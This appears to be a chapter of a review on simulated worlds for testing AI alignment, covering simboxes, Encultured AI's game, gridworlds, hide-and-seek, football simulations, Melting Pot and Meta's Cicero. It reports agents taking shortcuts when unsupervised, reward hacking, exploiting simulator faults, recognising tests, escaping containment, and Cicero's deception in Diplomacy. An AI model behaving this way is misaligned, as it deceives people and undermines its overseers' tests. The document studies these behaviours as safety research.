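The final choice is limited as a measurement because it is a single decision between two extremes, and the designers have already worked out which option is kind. An agent could make the sacrifice and still have been a terrible ruler in every case where kindness was harder to recognise. Cannell has a second measure that avoids some of this. The designers run several worlds in parallel, take the losing agents out of all of them, and let those agents choose which winner's world to live in. The losers can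 judge a winner by things the designers didn't think to label.

Simboxes can vary widely in complexity. Cannell thinks the simplest useful one is a text adventure in which a language model simulates the world. Agents type commands, including things to say to each other, and receive descriptions of what happens. Something like Minecraft would be more complex, and the most elaborate simbox would resemble the simulated reality of the film *The Matrix*, usually in a fantasy setting.

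Cannell uses a fantasy setting because he wants to test whether agents can invent things, and real technology would take too long to develop and might teach them about computers. A well-designed system of magic would compress centuries of development and give agents an intellectual puzzle that they have practical reasons to solve. It could include counterparts of particular inventions, such as spells equivalent to nuclear weapons. However, the designers write the rules of magic. Agents may combine spells in unexpected ways, as the CoastRunners boat combined its targets and lagoon, but they can't discover a danger that the rules don't permit.

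Cannell argues that testing in simboxes could be fairly cheap, because developers already pay for many exploratory training runs. If those runs took place in simboxes, the only extra cost might be one final run outside. Simulating a varied society would be harder. By Cannell's 2022 estimate, a cluster of 1,000 graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents in real time only if they shared most of their skills and memories. It would be hard to study how an agent treats those unlike it in a society of near-copies. Cannell proposes spreading the copies over many worlds and filling out the populations with simpler characters.

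### Soft bodies and human players

Encultured AI, a company founded by Andrew Critch and Nick Hay, argued in two posts from August 2022 that safety researchers mostly study abstract agents, while the beings an AI must look after are alive, have bodies and belong to cultures. To address this gap, it decided to begin with a physics engine for rich interaction between people and AI agents in a virtual world.

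Part of Encultured's reasoning is that people's bodies are soft, and an AI that helps them physically has to handle them accordingly. Living things also maintain boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, homes, national borders and even taboos in conversation. Encultured suggests that telling an AI to respect boundaries would often be more precise than telling it to "minimise side effects". For example, a robot can move a lot of gravel without hurting anyone, but even a small movement through someone's skin is serious.

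The company draws its evidence from biology. It cites Michael Levin's research, in which opening and closing the channels between cells could make healthy cells form tumours and genetically cancerous cells behave normally, without changing their genes. It also cites Jaak Panksepp's work on emotions that mammals share, and concludes that some values for managing boundaries may be simple enough for genes to encode. This evidence supports the idea that boundaries matter to living things, but it doesn't establish that an AI trained to respect them in a game would respect them elsewhere.

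Encultured also wanted tests of whether an AI can improve health at several levels at once, since a person can have a sick organ, a bad relationship or an unhealthy community. Such tests seem to need more than a soft-body physics engine, because a treatment that suits a patient can harm a family or a town. The company also wanted the simulation to include simplified human-like cultures, because people acquire many of their values from one another and an AI that joins in may change those values. Communities and cultures may not need realistic physics, though people learn a culture partly through gestures and shared physical tasks.

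Encultured also wanted real people in its world. The company argued that whether an AI can align its values with another agent's is a more interesting question when that agent is human. Its founders first thought of paying participants, then decided to offer something people would want anyway. They considered farming tools, social media, therapy, education and healthcare before choosing video games. Farming tools would involve too few people, and social media had no good way to represent soft bodies. A game could simulate physical assistance and attract many players, who would pay for what they found fun.

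The company proposed a simple test. If a new AI joins the game and ruins it for everyone, by wrecking what players have built or spoiling their culture, its developers probably shouldn't release it into the real world. Fun is an imperfect measure, though, and one reader objected that game companies profit from making games addictive. An AI that kept people playing for longer than they wished could raise the company's revenue while serving its players badly.

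Healthcare was Encultured's close second choice in 2022, when the main obstacle was privacy rules on medical data, and the company later moved into that field. On its blog, the company described its gaming work as research on interaction between people and AI that was always meant to help beyond entertainment, and healthcare as "a likely next step for us after gaming". Its long-term vision was technology that could repair damage to cells, organs, individuals and perhaps groups, so it kept its interest in health at several scales after the move. According to the MATS profile page *Andrew Critch*, the company now does business as HealthcareAgents.

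*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) describes how patients hire the company to collect their medical records, research a health question and help them prepare for an appointment. Critch's larger aim is to preserve industries that specifically care for humans, so that businesses keep an interest in policies that keep people alive and well. These reasons explain the choice of healthcare but don't show whether the game was a good idea, so the move to healthcare is weak evidence about whether such worlds can test alignment. Two years after the game was announced, a reader asked Critch for a post-mortem to find out whether another team should pick up the idea.

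### The dispute over exact physics

The three designs require different things:

| Design | Physics | Partners | Rivals | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanksWorld | driving and shooting | yes, some imitating humans | yes | through recorded play |
| Simbox | enough to make the world rich | yes | yes | as outside judges, rarely inside |
| Encultured's game | bodies that an agent can help or hurt | yes | not a stated requirement | yes, as players |

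Partners are the only feature that all three proposals clearly require. Cannell holds that "the exact physics of a simbox don't matter much", because an intelligent agent learns the rules of whatever world it lives in. A simbox needs to copy real physics only as far as that makes the world more interesting for developing and testing agents.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made a related argument about a different question: how much computation it would take to produce human-level intelligence by simulating evolution. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, disputes an estimate that evolution has used about 10^41 operations. The estimate assumes that animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds and that all their brains together perform about 10^25 operations a second. Sempere objects that this counts only the brains.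 What a neuron does depends on the stimuli it receives, so the simulation must also include the environment that produces them.

Christiano had already argued, in a podcast interview, that almost all the relevant complexity comes from other organisms, which any simulation of evolution already has to include. In his view, human intelligence doesn't depend on exactly how materials break, and an arbitrary complicated rule for breaking would probably work as well as real chemistry. Sempere knew of these arguments but disagrees, and thinks the complexity of the real world was crucial. Neither view is based on an experiment, since nobody can run evolution again with simpler chemistry.

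Christiano says this argument holds only until the organisms start to build technology that depends on how materials really behave. That limit hardly matters for studying the origins of intelligence, which has already emerged by then, but it matters a great deal for safety, because agents become dangerous at roughly that point. An arbitrary rule for how things break may be good enough to produce a clever agent but tell us very little about which weapons or machines it could make in the real world. Cannell's magic is an attempt to get past this limit without realistic materials, and it works only to the extent that the designers have anticipated the important kinds of power.

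Encultured and Cannell disagree mainly about text adventures, the simplest worlds in Cannell's range. Encultured wants soft bodies and boundaries, but a crude simulation of a soft body could have both, and Cannell expects the richer simboxes to approximate solid objects and fluids. In a text adventure, an agent can type that it helps an old man out of a chair, and the language model may reply that the man thanks it. Nothing in the exchange depends on how hard the agent pulled, so researchers can't test physical care this way, however intelligent the agent is.

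On the forum LessWrong, a developer of physics simulations described an idea for a world with many agents and rich physical interaction, in which researchers could try to break an agent's willingness to accept correction. The developer wasn't sure whether deeper physics would add enough over something like a gridworld, or which research would be impossible without it.

The developer also gave the best practical argument for physics, which is that it is much easier to check whether an agent stamped on another player's head than to decide whether a passage of text violated that player's values. A simulator records every contact and force, so a short program could search millions of hours of play for injuries. This would make the failure checks in Kalai's proposal much easier to write, but only for some kinds of harm. The record of a surgeon's cut may look a lot like the record of a stabbing,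 and a lie can ruin someone without injuring them physically.

A gridworld can record injuries as reliably as a world with deeper physics if its designers have listed them, so the case for deeper physics depends on the injuries that nobody listed. Researchers could test whether these unlisted injuries matter by building the same dilemma in both kinds of world and checking whether the same agents behave badly in both. If they do, the gridworld is enough for that dilemma.

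Releasing a world with deep physics might not help safety, even if the physics is useful for research. The developer feared that a decent, flexible open-source framework would almost unavoidably help other AI work more than safety, although perhaps not on a dangerous scale. This is plausible, since DeepMind adopted Unity because it wanted richer physics to build more general intelligence. The safety-specific parts, such as a separate count of destroyed bystanders, are small and easy to write, while the engine is expensive to build and anyone can use it. Safety researchers could avoid much of the problem by releasing only scenarios and scoring methods for existing engines, which would also save them the cost of building one.

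### Rich enough to test, too poor to escape

Realism is risky as well as expensive. The world must resemble ours closely enough to show whether an agent is aligned, but each added similarity could help the agent work out that it is in a simulation or escape from it. Peter McCluskey, who saw a fair amount of promise in Cannell's proposal, named this trade-off as a main concern in his review.

Cannell proposes controlling what the agents know. They are born in the simulation, in a world without advanced technology, and have no words for "computer" or "simulation". Their senses fit the world they live in, so an agent raised in a cartoon would have no more reason to believe in our reality than we have to believe in one with four dimensions of space. Information mostly flows out of the simulation, and researchers might take only a score from a risky agent. Cannell also doubts that raw talent could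 overcome this ignorance, because an Einstein raised in a village in 400 BCE might have become a Plato but would more likely have become a farmer.

The physics helps with containment too. In reply to McCluskey, Cannell explained that minds in a simbox are not made of the world's matter and that nothing in that world can compute, so agents can't build a computer. But this also prevents researchers from learning whether agents would try to copy themselves onto one, which Kovarik and colleagues list among the ways to get around restrictions. Cannell accepted that uploading human minds, which McCluskey regards as a key test of an AI's respect for people, may be hard to represent in such a world.

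McCluskey worried most that the designers wouldn't have enough computing power to make the world realistic. A small village may be enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but it can't show how an agent treats outsiders, because everyone in a village knows everyone else. A world with few resources might also make agents less ambitious than they would be in ours. If the designers make the universe look vast instead, an agent might try to use a planet's worth of resources, and the designers would then have to stop the simulation or reveal that it is one.

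Cannell replied that games already generate enormous landscapes and populations in detail only where somebody is looking, so making a world seem large takes little computation. McCluskey remained sceptical, with some reason. A game can generate scenery when an agent looks at it, but it can't so easily generate on demand a foreign people with its own interests and a long memory of past wrongs. McCluskey was fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if they made that their top priority, and moderately worried about what would happen once they started trading it off against other goals.

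Cannell worries less about agents escaping than about their believing that some higher being is judging them, which they could do without knowing anything about computers. An agent that expects a reward after death for good behaviour has a selfish reason to act altruistically, so the judges can no longer tell which motive it is acting on. Human cultures have repeatedly developed such beliefs. Cannell would therefore give agents philosophies without divine judgement, or religions that judge something unrelated to kindness. One model is the Aztec afterlife, which depended largely on how a person died. McCluskey thought this took the resemblance between AIs and humans too far, and suspected that simulating the populations needed for such religions to develop would take too much computing power anyway.

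### Agents that already know about computers

The plan depends on raising agents in ignorance, but AI companies train their leading models on huge amounts of internet text, including science fiction, papers on AI safety and Cannell's own description of the simbox. Cannell foresaw this problem and advised against putting an AI that had "digested much of our internet" in a simbox, because it might be hard to contain and its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test. Researchers have since observed models considering whether their surroundings are simulated.

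Even a text adventure, the cheapest simbox, has this problem. If language models play the characters, they will probably recognise that they are in a text adventure, because they were trained on text from the internet. The model that plays the world was trained on the same material and could introduce a modern idea into a medieval village.

Developers could instead train agents from scratch without internet data. These agents would be weaker, since Cannell argues that an agent's training data completely constrain what it can do in practice. They would also differ from the agents people eventually use. In Cannell's plan, developers test a design in the simbox, then train the successful design on richer data outside (or transfer the agent itself, if it is especially promising). The test is informative only if altruism comes mainly from the design. But Cannell also calls control of the training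 environment a very powerful way to shape an adult mind. If that is right, the same design might produce an altruistic agent in the simbox and a quite different one when trained on internet data. CoinRun provides a small example of this sensitivity, since moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels was enough to change which goal the agents learned.

Encultured's game faced the problem more directly, because the human players would know that they were in a game and would talk about it. One critic argued that any human-level AI would soon realise this too, and that researchers could then learn almost nothing from its behaviour about how it would act in reality. Restricting the game to a few careful experts would help, but would yield far less data. A model may behave better than it otherwise would because it expects its examiners to be watching, or it may behave worse because it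 thinks the game world is unreal, for example by destroying a village, as many kind people do in video games.

An AI's awareness that it is in a simulation undermines tests of skill less than tests of motive. If an AI that is trying to help crushes a soft body or fails to notice that a player wants to be left alone, its beliefs about the simulation don't explain the failure, and it will probably make similar mistakes with real people. The parts of Encultured's plan that concern bodies and boundaries could therefore still be useful with internet-trained models. The final choice between power and sacrifice in Cannell's simbox is more vulnerable because it tests motive, and a model that has read about the simbox may know which answer its designers hope for.

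## Experiments on physics and competition inside simulation

Experiments can partly settle whether a safety test needs deep physics, and the obvious baseline is a world with hardly any physics and no rivals. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of such worlds from DeepMind, puts an agent on a board of at most ten squares by ten and lets it move up, down, left or right. On several boards, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for every step. It learns from this score, but the researchers also keep a second score that the agent never sees and that takes safety into account.

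### What a bare board can measure

One board measures side effects by placing a box between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways, which leaves room to push it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the board and reports the scores for each route. The short route earns 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones, because the hidden score deducts ten for a box in a corner. The longer route earns 43 on both. An agent that learns only from the visible score therefore gains two points by pushing the box into the corner.

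Another board tests whether an agent behaves differently when it is unsupervised. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. An agent that takes a shortcut loses 30 points if the supervisor is present, but the hidden score deducts those points every time. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on these boards. Both ignored what happened to the box and took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for pursuing a goal beyond its reward.

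Language models also do badly on these boards, though not always for the reason a board was built to detect. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 visible points and 13.39 hidden points on the supervisor board. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so this gap is not evidence of misbehaviour behind the supervisor's back. The scores are consistent with this, since an agent that always takes a shortcut worth about 43 points before any penalty would average 28 visible points and 13 hidden ones. The prompt had not mentioned the penalty. The researchers then trained smaller models on the visible score. The largest reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden points in a run that ended before training had settled. An agent that showed the behaviour the board was designed to catch, taking the long way only when watched, would score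 roughly the same.

A good score can also mislead. On a board that tests whether agents interfere with their own off-switch, one model scored very well because it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

A bare gridworld is good for testing whether an agent will exploit a loophole that researchers already understand, and whether a proposed remedy works. The researchers know the best possible score, can repeat episodes easily, and have few other explanations for the result to rule out. This supports the guess that misspecified goals can be studied without physics or opponents. But a bare gridworld can reveal only the harms that its designers listed. Leike and colleagues left out multi-agent problems because these were harder to express on a grid, and they named three-dimensional worlds with physics as a next step.

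### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

Two years later, OpenAI built a world with both physics and opponents. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders play against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls, with three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Any agent can grab a nearby object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agents are simple spheres that push themselves around, so they have to learn the physics of the boxes and ramps but not how to balance or walk.

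An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, every hider gains a point while all the hiders are out of sight and loses a point while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. A hider who stands in the open therefore costs the whole team, and nothing in the reward refers to boxes or ramps. (There is also a penalty for straying too far from the play area.)

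The agents learned by *self-play*, which means training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. All of them shared one policy but acted separately on what they could see, so their opponents were always about as good as they were. Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Stage | New strategy | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | present early on |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock them | about 25 million episodes |
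| 3 | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | another 75 million |
| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | another 10 million |
| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | 380 million in total |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | more again, with no figure given |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

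A sequence like this is an *autocurriculum*, in which agents create ever harder problems for one another by adapting. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and illustrated it with a one-player version of Go. If the goal is to surround as much of the board as possible, the player's best plan is to line the edge with stones, and after that there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent who wants the same territory, every good plan gives the other player a reason to find a counter. Leibo and colleagues claimed only that the problems may become more complex under certain conditions, and Baker and colleagues doubted that their own game would produce a seventh stage.

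### What the strategies depended on

To find out whether the opponents mattered, Baker and colleagues compared the game with training driven by curiosity, in which agents earned rewards for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When only new box positions counted as new situations, the agents moved the boxes a great deal. When the boxes' rotation and speed also counted, or everything the agents could observe, the agents moved the boxes much less because they could reach countless new situations without doing anything interesting. In its post on the study, OpenAI describes the curious agents as moving objects in a seemingly undirected way.

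Distance moved is a crude measure, since an agent can move a box a long way to no purpose. The more useful finding is that the researchers had to specify what the curious agents should explore, while competing against opponents gave the hiders a reason to use boxes without that guidance.

Competition alone did not produce all six stages. Further tests measured how many stages still appeared as the world was simplified step by step. With random walls, all six appeared even when each team had one member and there were always seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, full-sized teams reached four stages and one-against-one games reached only two. In some of those one-against-one games, the hiders just ran away behind boxes that they used as movable shields. Walls may have helped because a hider beside one needs fewer boxes for a shelter, which makes the first successful shelter easier to find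 by chance.

The method of training mattered too. The standard set-up took 34 hours to reach the fourth stage. Runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached it, and neither did runs in which the part of the system that estimates future reward had access only to the agent's own observations. When a world produces no interesting behaviour, the cause may therefore be too little training rather than a flaw in the world, so an uneventful safety test is not necessarily reassuring.

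The skills were also less general than they looked. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. Hide-and-seek training helped slightly on three of them. On a task about remembering where hidden boxes had gone, curiosity-driven training worked slightly better. On a shelter-building task, the hide-and-seek agents learned a little more slowly than agents with no earlier training, although they had built shelters over hundreds of millions of episodes. If a skill can fail to carry over to another task in the same simulator, we can't assume that it will carry over to a real warehouse.

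### Faults in the physics

The fifth strategy depended on a mistake. A person standing on a crate can't drag it along by its handle, because the pull on the crate and the push of the person's feet cancel out. In OpenAI's world, an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground, so a seeker that stood on a box and held on to it could carry the box along. Other tricks relied on how the simulator handled collisions. According to the technology site Packt Hub, hiders found a way to remove ramps from the play area altogether, and seekers found that they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. (Navigation agents in another simulator learned to slide along walls.)

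A safety test needs a world in which agents can do things its designers didn't foresee, and this one qualifies. The seekers still got in after the hiders had locked away both ramps, which is a small example of agents getting around a restriction by a route nobody knew existed. But the route existed only because of an error in the simulation, and seekers with real boxes would have stayed outside. The fifth stage is therefore good evidence that agents under competitive pressure will find what is possible in their world, but it doesn't show what is possible in the real world.

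Experiments inside one simulator can't show whether a strategy depends on a fault in its physics. By removing walls or opponents, researchers can show what a strategy needs in that simulator, and the hide-and-seek study did this well. But every run has the same fault, so a strategy that depends on it will look as dependable in these comparisons as one that would work with real boxes. To tell the two apart, researchers have to repair the fault and train again, use a different physics engine (whose errors are likely to be different), or try the strategy on real objects.

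Some of the surprising behavior did not depend on a fault in the simulator. In a variant of the game, seekers scored by collecting food and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, ready to fetch a box once the others were clear.

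The study's most interesting result for safety research may be that agents with the job of protecting something found it easier to lock up their rivals. Nobody had listed imprisonment among the things a hider might do. Pushing and walling in don't depend on errors in the physics or require very detailed physics, so a board with pushable pieces might well allow the same strategy.

### Football with a body and football with buttons

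In DeepMind's simulated football, the players' bodies are hard to control and the objects are easy to handle, the reverse of hide-and-seek. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) gave each player a human-shaped body with 56 separately controllable joint movements. The agent chooses new target positions for these joints every 30 milliseconds, and the player falls over if it chooses badly.

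Training had three stages. First, the researchers trained a module to imitate about an hour and three-quarters of recorded movement from people acting out football scenes. The module turns a rough intention into joint movements, and it stayed fixed in the later stages. In the second stage, agents practised four drills alone: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target. In the third, a population of 16 agents played matches of two against two. A penalty discouraged them from straying too far from what the drills had taught, and small extra rewards encouraged them to approach the ball and send it towards the opposing goal. This stage took six weeks.

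Liu and colleagues measured cooperation partly by the share of time in which exactly one member of a team was within two metres of the ball. This share fell during the first day of training, as both players chased the ball, and later rose above 85 percent. By the end, 6 percent of touches were passes of at least five metres. The researchers also staged five-second situations in which kicking towards a teammate on one wing should have helped. Early in training, the players tended to kick the other way. By the end, they kicked towards the teammate's side 60 percent of the time, slightly better than the 50 percent expected from a player who ignores the teammate.

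The rewards didn't directly encourage passing or spreading out, so Liu and colleagues attribute both behaviours to the pressure to win. That is plausible, although they didn't train a comparison group against opponents that didn't improve. When they added extra rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for covering more of the pitch, the teams did worse overall and moved the ball towards the goal about 30 percent more slowly.

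Leaving out the drills did far more harm. In two of three training runs, the players never learned to run and rolled across the pitch instead. In the third they ran, but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands, which the rules allowed. Players who had the drills but were rewarded only for goals learned to score but couldn't get up after a fall. Every version used the same movement module, so the experiments didn't test the effect of leaving out the first stage.

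Unlike riding a box, rolling is something a real body can do. But the simulated players had no muscles or tendons and never got tired, so the simulator may have made rolling seem a better strategy than it is.

Competition also taught agents less at first when their bodies were hard to control. The spheres in hide-and-seek learned to use tools through self-play alone, while the humanoids needed human recordings and drills before self-play led to anything like football. This is a problem for safety research, because the more designers teach agents before the game starts, the harder it is to tell whether the agents' behavior comes from the game or from the earlier training. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) tries to reduce the need for this training by using self-play to discover the basic movements too. Other researchers have extended competitive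 training to football played by two-legged agents and volleyball played by drones.

Google's football game avoids the problem by simplifying control. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent 19 commands, such as "short pass", "shot" and "sprint", and the game engine works out the movements. The game has full teams of eleven, offside, fouls and yellow cards, all of which DeepMind's version lacks, and a single six-core machine can simulate about 140 million steps a day. Even with simple controls, the agent found an exploit. It used a command for choosing which defender to control to hand play back to the game's built-in program, and the researchers removed the command.

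The version with buttons is better for studying when agents pass, because they don't have to learn to stand up first. In one exercise, three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper. After 50 million steps, a policy that controlled one attacker scored an average of 0.68 goals per attempt, compared with 0.86 for a policy that controlled all three. The buttons are a serious limitation for studying physical harm, because the designers wrote both the sliding tackle and the rule that punishes it, and an agent can't invent a new way to injure an opponent. The humanoids could have invented one, but Liu and colleagues had no rule against fouls and didn't report injuries.

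Kurach and colleagues also found that an agent trained against a single opponent can learn very narrow skills. Agent A learned to beat the built-in program by 4.25 goals on average. Agent B trained only against a frozen copy of A and beat it by 11.93 goals, yet B did no better than a draw against the built-in program, with an average goal difference of −0.27. B had learned to exploit A's weaknesses rather than to play football well in general. A safety test with one fixed rival could go wrong in the same way, measuring little beyond how an agent treats that rival.

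### Larger worlds without solid objects

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) simulates populations that evolve without any reward, and varies the size of their world in regular steps. Agents need water, energy and biomass (edible matter) to survive, and an agent that collects enough can produce a slightly altered copy of itself. The world is a grid where water flows downhill, but it contains no solid objects to push or stack. The smallest version is 64 by 64 squares and starts with 128 agents, and the largest is 1,024 by 1,024 and starts with 32,768.

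On a map with a beach, agents that wandered inland died of thirst and left their biomass behind, so food piled up where nobody could safely reach it. Some populations eventually evolved agents that walked inland, ate, and returned to the water. The researchers called this mining and counted it whenever the biomass on land fell at least 10 percent below its peak. Among agents with a built-in compass, mining appeared in all four runs at every size from 256 squares a side upwards, and less reliably in smaller worlds. Without a compass it appeared in only one of four runs even in the largest world. Small populations were also more likely to die out. (The paper contradicts itself on whether mining starts sooner in large worlds, so the result concerns reliability and not speed.)

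In a separate experiment, the agents could attack one another. Those that could see their surroundings attacked less often than blind ones, and about three-quarters of the sighted agents' attacks killed. Killing was a built-in action, so the agents only had to evolve when to use it, whereas the seekers who rode boxes also had to discover what to do.

These results are evidence against realistic physics being the main source of complex behaviour. Agents needed only a larger population, a larger space and one useful sense to exploit a resource that had killed their ancestors. However, the main comparison can't separate the effect of more space from that of more rivals, because the starting population grew in proportion to the world, at one agent for every 32 squares.

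Designers may not be able to choose a game world's physical layout separately from its opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a training program that chooses both the map and the opponent for agents playing laser tag, favoring combinations in which the agent still has much to learn. The chosen maps gained more and more walls as training went on. They also grew larger at first, but shrank once stronger opponents had joined the population, because players meet more often on a small map. The most instructive level of physical complexity therefore depended on the opponents' skill, so a designer who fixes the map before choosing the opponents may pick the wrong level.

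## Experiments on cooperation, negotiation and betrayal

The best map for training depends on the opponents because, to an agent, the other players are part of the environment. A closed gate and a player standing in the gateway block the same path, and the agent has to learn what each will do next. If a different player takes over, the agent is in a new environment even though the map is the same. The simulated footballers learned to spread out and pass under these conditions, but their teammates shared their goal. Outside games, most partners share only some of our interests.

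The standard example is a *social dilemma*, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Suppose Ann and Ben live beside a river, where berries grow badly when the water is dirty. Each can spend the day picking berries or cleaning the river.

| | Ben cleans | Ben picks |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cleans | Ann 3, Ben 3 | Ann 0, Ben 5 |
| Ann picks | Ann 5, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 1 |

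Ann does better by picking than by cleaning, whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cleans, and 1 instead of 0 if he picks. Ben faces the same choice, so both pick and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cleaned.

Repetition can change this. Suppose that after each day there is a probability p of another, and that Ben cleans until Ann first lets him down and then never cleans again. Ann can expect 3/(1 − p) in total if she always cleans. If she always picks, she gets 5 on the first day and 1 on every later day, or 5 + p/(1 − p) in total. Cleaning is at least as good when

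3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. This works only because Ben retaliates. If he went on cleaning regardless, Ann would do best to pick every day, however long they knew each other.

A designer can also remove the dilemma during training by giving both players the average of their rewards. If Ben cleans, Ann then gets 3 for cleaning and 2.5 for picking. If Ben picks, she gets 2.5 for cleaning and 1 for picking. Cleaning is now always better, but an agent trained this way has never needed to watch for cheats, so when it first meets a selfish partner, it will clean while the partner picks and get 0.

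### Familiar rules, unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may score well only because they have got used to one another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) presents DeepMind's Melting Pot, which tests for this by splitting each game into two parts. The *substrate* is the physical part, which includes the map, the objects and the rules for how things move. The *background population* is a set of other players with their own policies. Melting Pot lets agents train together in a substrate for as long as their developers like, then tests them there with a background population they have never met.

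Leibo and colleagues explain the tests using the example of self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers or the majority on the road. In "visitor" tests, the agents being tested are outnumbered and may have to fit in with local customs. In "resident" tests, they are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. A third test fills the game with copies of a single agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

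Making new partners takes much less work than making new games. The researchers rewarded background players for particular events, such as cleaning a square of river, and combined the resulting habits with simple rules. One background player in Clean Up, a game much like Ann and Ben's, cleans only if others are cleaning. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 test scenarios, and the second has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. All the games take place on flat grids. Leibo and colleagues left out games involving physics and games based on language.

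Agents often did well in training but badly with unfamiliar partners. Some of the clearest failures came from agents trained with shared rewards. In a game based on the stag hunt, where players gain most by hunting together but a lone hunter risks getting nothing, these agents scored about as well in training as selfish agents that used the same two learning methods. With unfamiliar partners, their scores fell closer to those of an agent acting at random. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained with shared rewards did significantly better than random. A good agent apparently has to cooperate conditionally, which neither kind of training taught reliably.

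In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, agents trained with one method did well in training and in most tests, but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some agents had specialised in jobs that were useful only if other agents did the rest.

Melting Pot's main score counts only what the tested agents earn. Leibo and colleagues also measured what the unfamiliar agents they played with earned, as a possible sign of how trained agents would affect people, and found that these partners earned more on average alongside agents trained to share. An agent that lets others take advantage of it can therefore rank low while its partners do well. Safety researchers may care more about the partners' earnings, and a developer who picks agents by the main score could be selecting against generosity.

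*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes other ways scores can mislead. In one cooking scenario, an agent acting at random beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent cooks. In Coins, another social dilemma, all the trained agents seemed to do well, but only because the random agent that set the bottom of the scale scored so badly. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate.

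Agapiou and colleagues consider social generalisation, the ability to cope with unfamiliar social situations, the key kind of generalisation to measure. They argue that human perception, memory and planning are unremarkable for a mammal of our size and that our social abilities set us apart. They also argue that any AI agent put to use will join a human society. The second reason is stronger for safety purposes because it doesn't depend on what made humans intelligent. But Melting Pot assumes that agents already know the physical environment they are tested in. The CoinRun agents pursued the wrong goal when only a coin had moved, and real deployment usually changes both the physical environment and the people and agents in it.

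The same method works with language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams built agents around the same small language model, Gemma 2. The agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between villages threatened by raiders. Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher on the development scenarios than on the 14 held back for the final test. Such drops are common, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the entrants had fitted their agents to particular scenarios. The average final score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, but today's models are far stronger, so this is weak evidence of how they would score.

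### Diplomacy and the honesty of Cicero

Success in the board game Diplomacy depends almost entirely on negotiation. Seven players, each commanding a European power before the First World War, talk in private, then write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. Players need one another's support to gain much ground, but no rule makes them keep their promises. The game requires no physical skill, since an army ordered into Burgundy goes there unless other armies stop it.

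In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. One part of Cicero predicted the other players' moves and planned its own. A language model then wrote messages to match the moves Cicero currently intended to make. Meta's researchers chose this design to make Cicero honest and good at coordinating, and accepted that it might tell a player that it planned to attack them. They also added filters that blocked some messages, including ones that gave too much away.

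Peter Park and colleagues argued in 2024 that Cicero deceived people anyway. In one example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then assured England that it would help if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed it. They also describe an alliance that Cicero agreed to and later broke. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) accepts this conclusion, stating that Cicero acted deceptively although Meta had trained it to be honest.

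Meta's team had called Cicero largely honest and said that it would not intentionally betray an ally. On this account, a broken promise can reflect a change of plan, because Cicero replanned as the game developed and the promise may have matched its plan at the time. This is a reasonable defence of the broken alliance but a weak defence of the reassurance to England, which Cicero gave after it had agreed on the attack.

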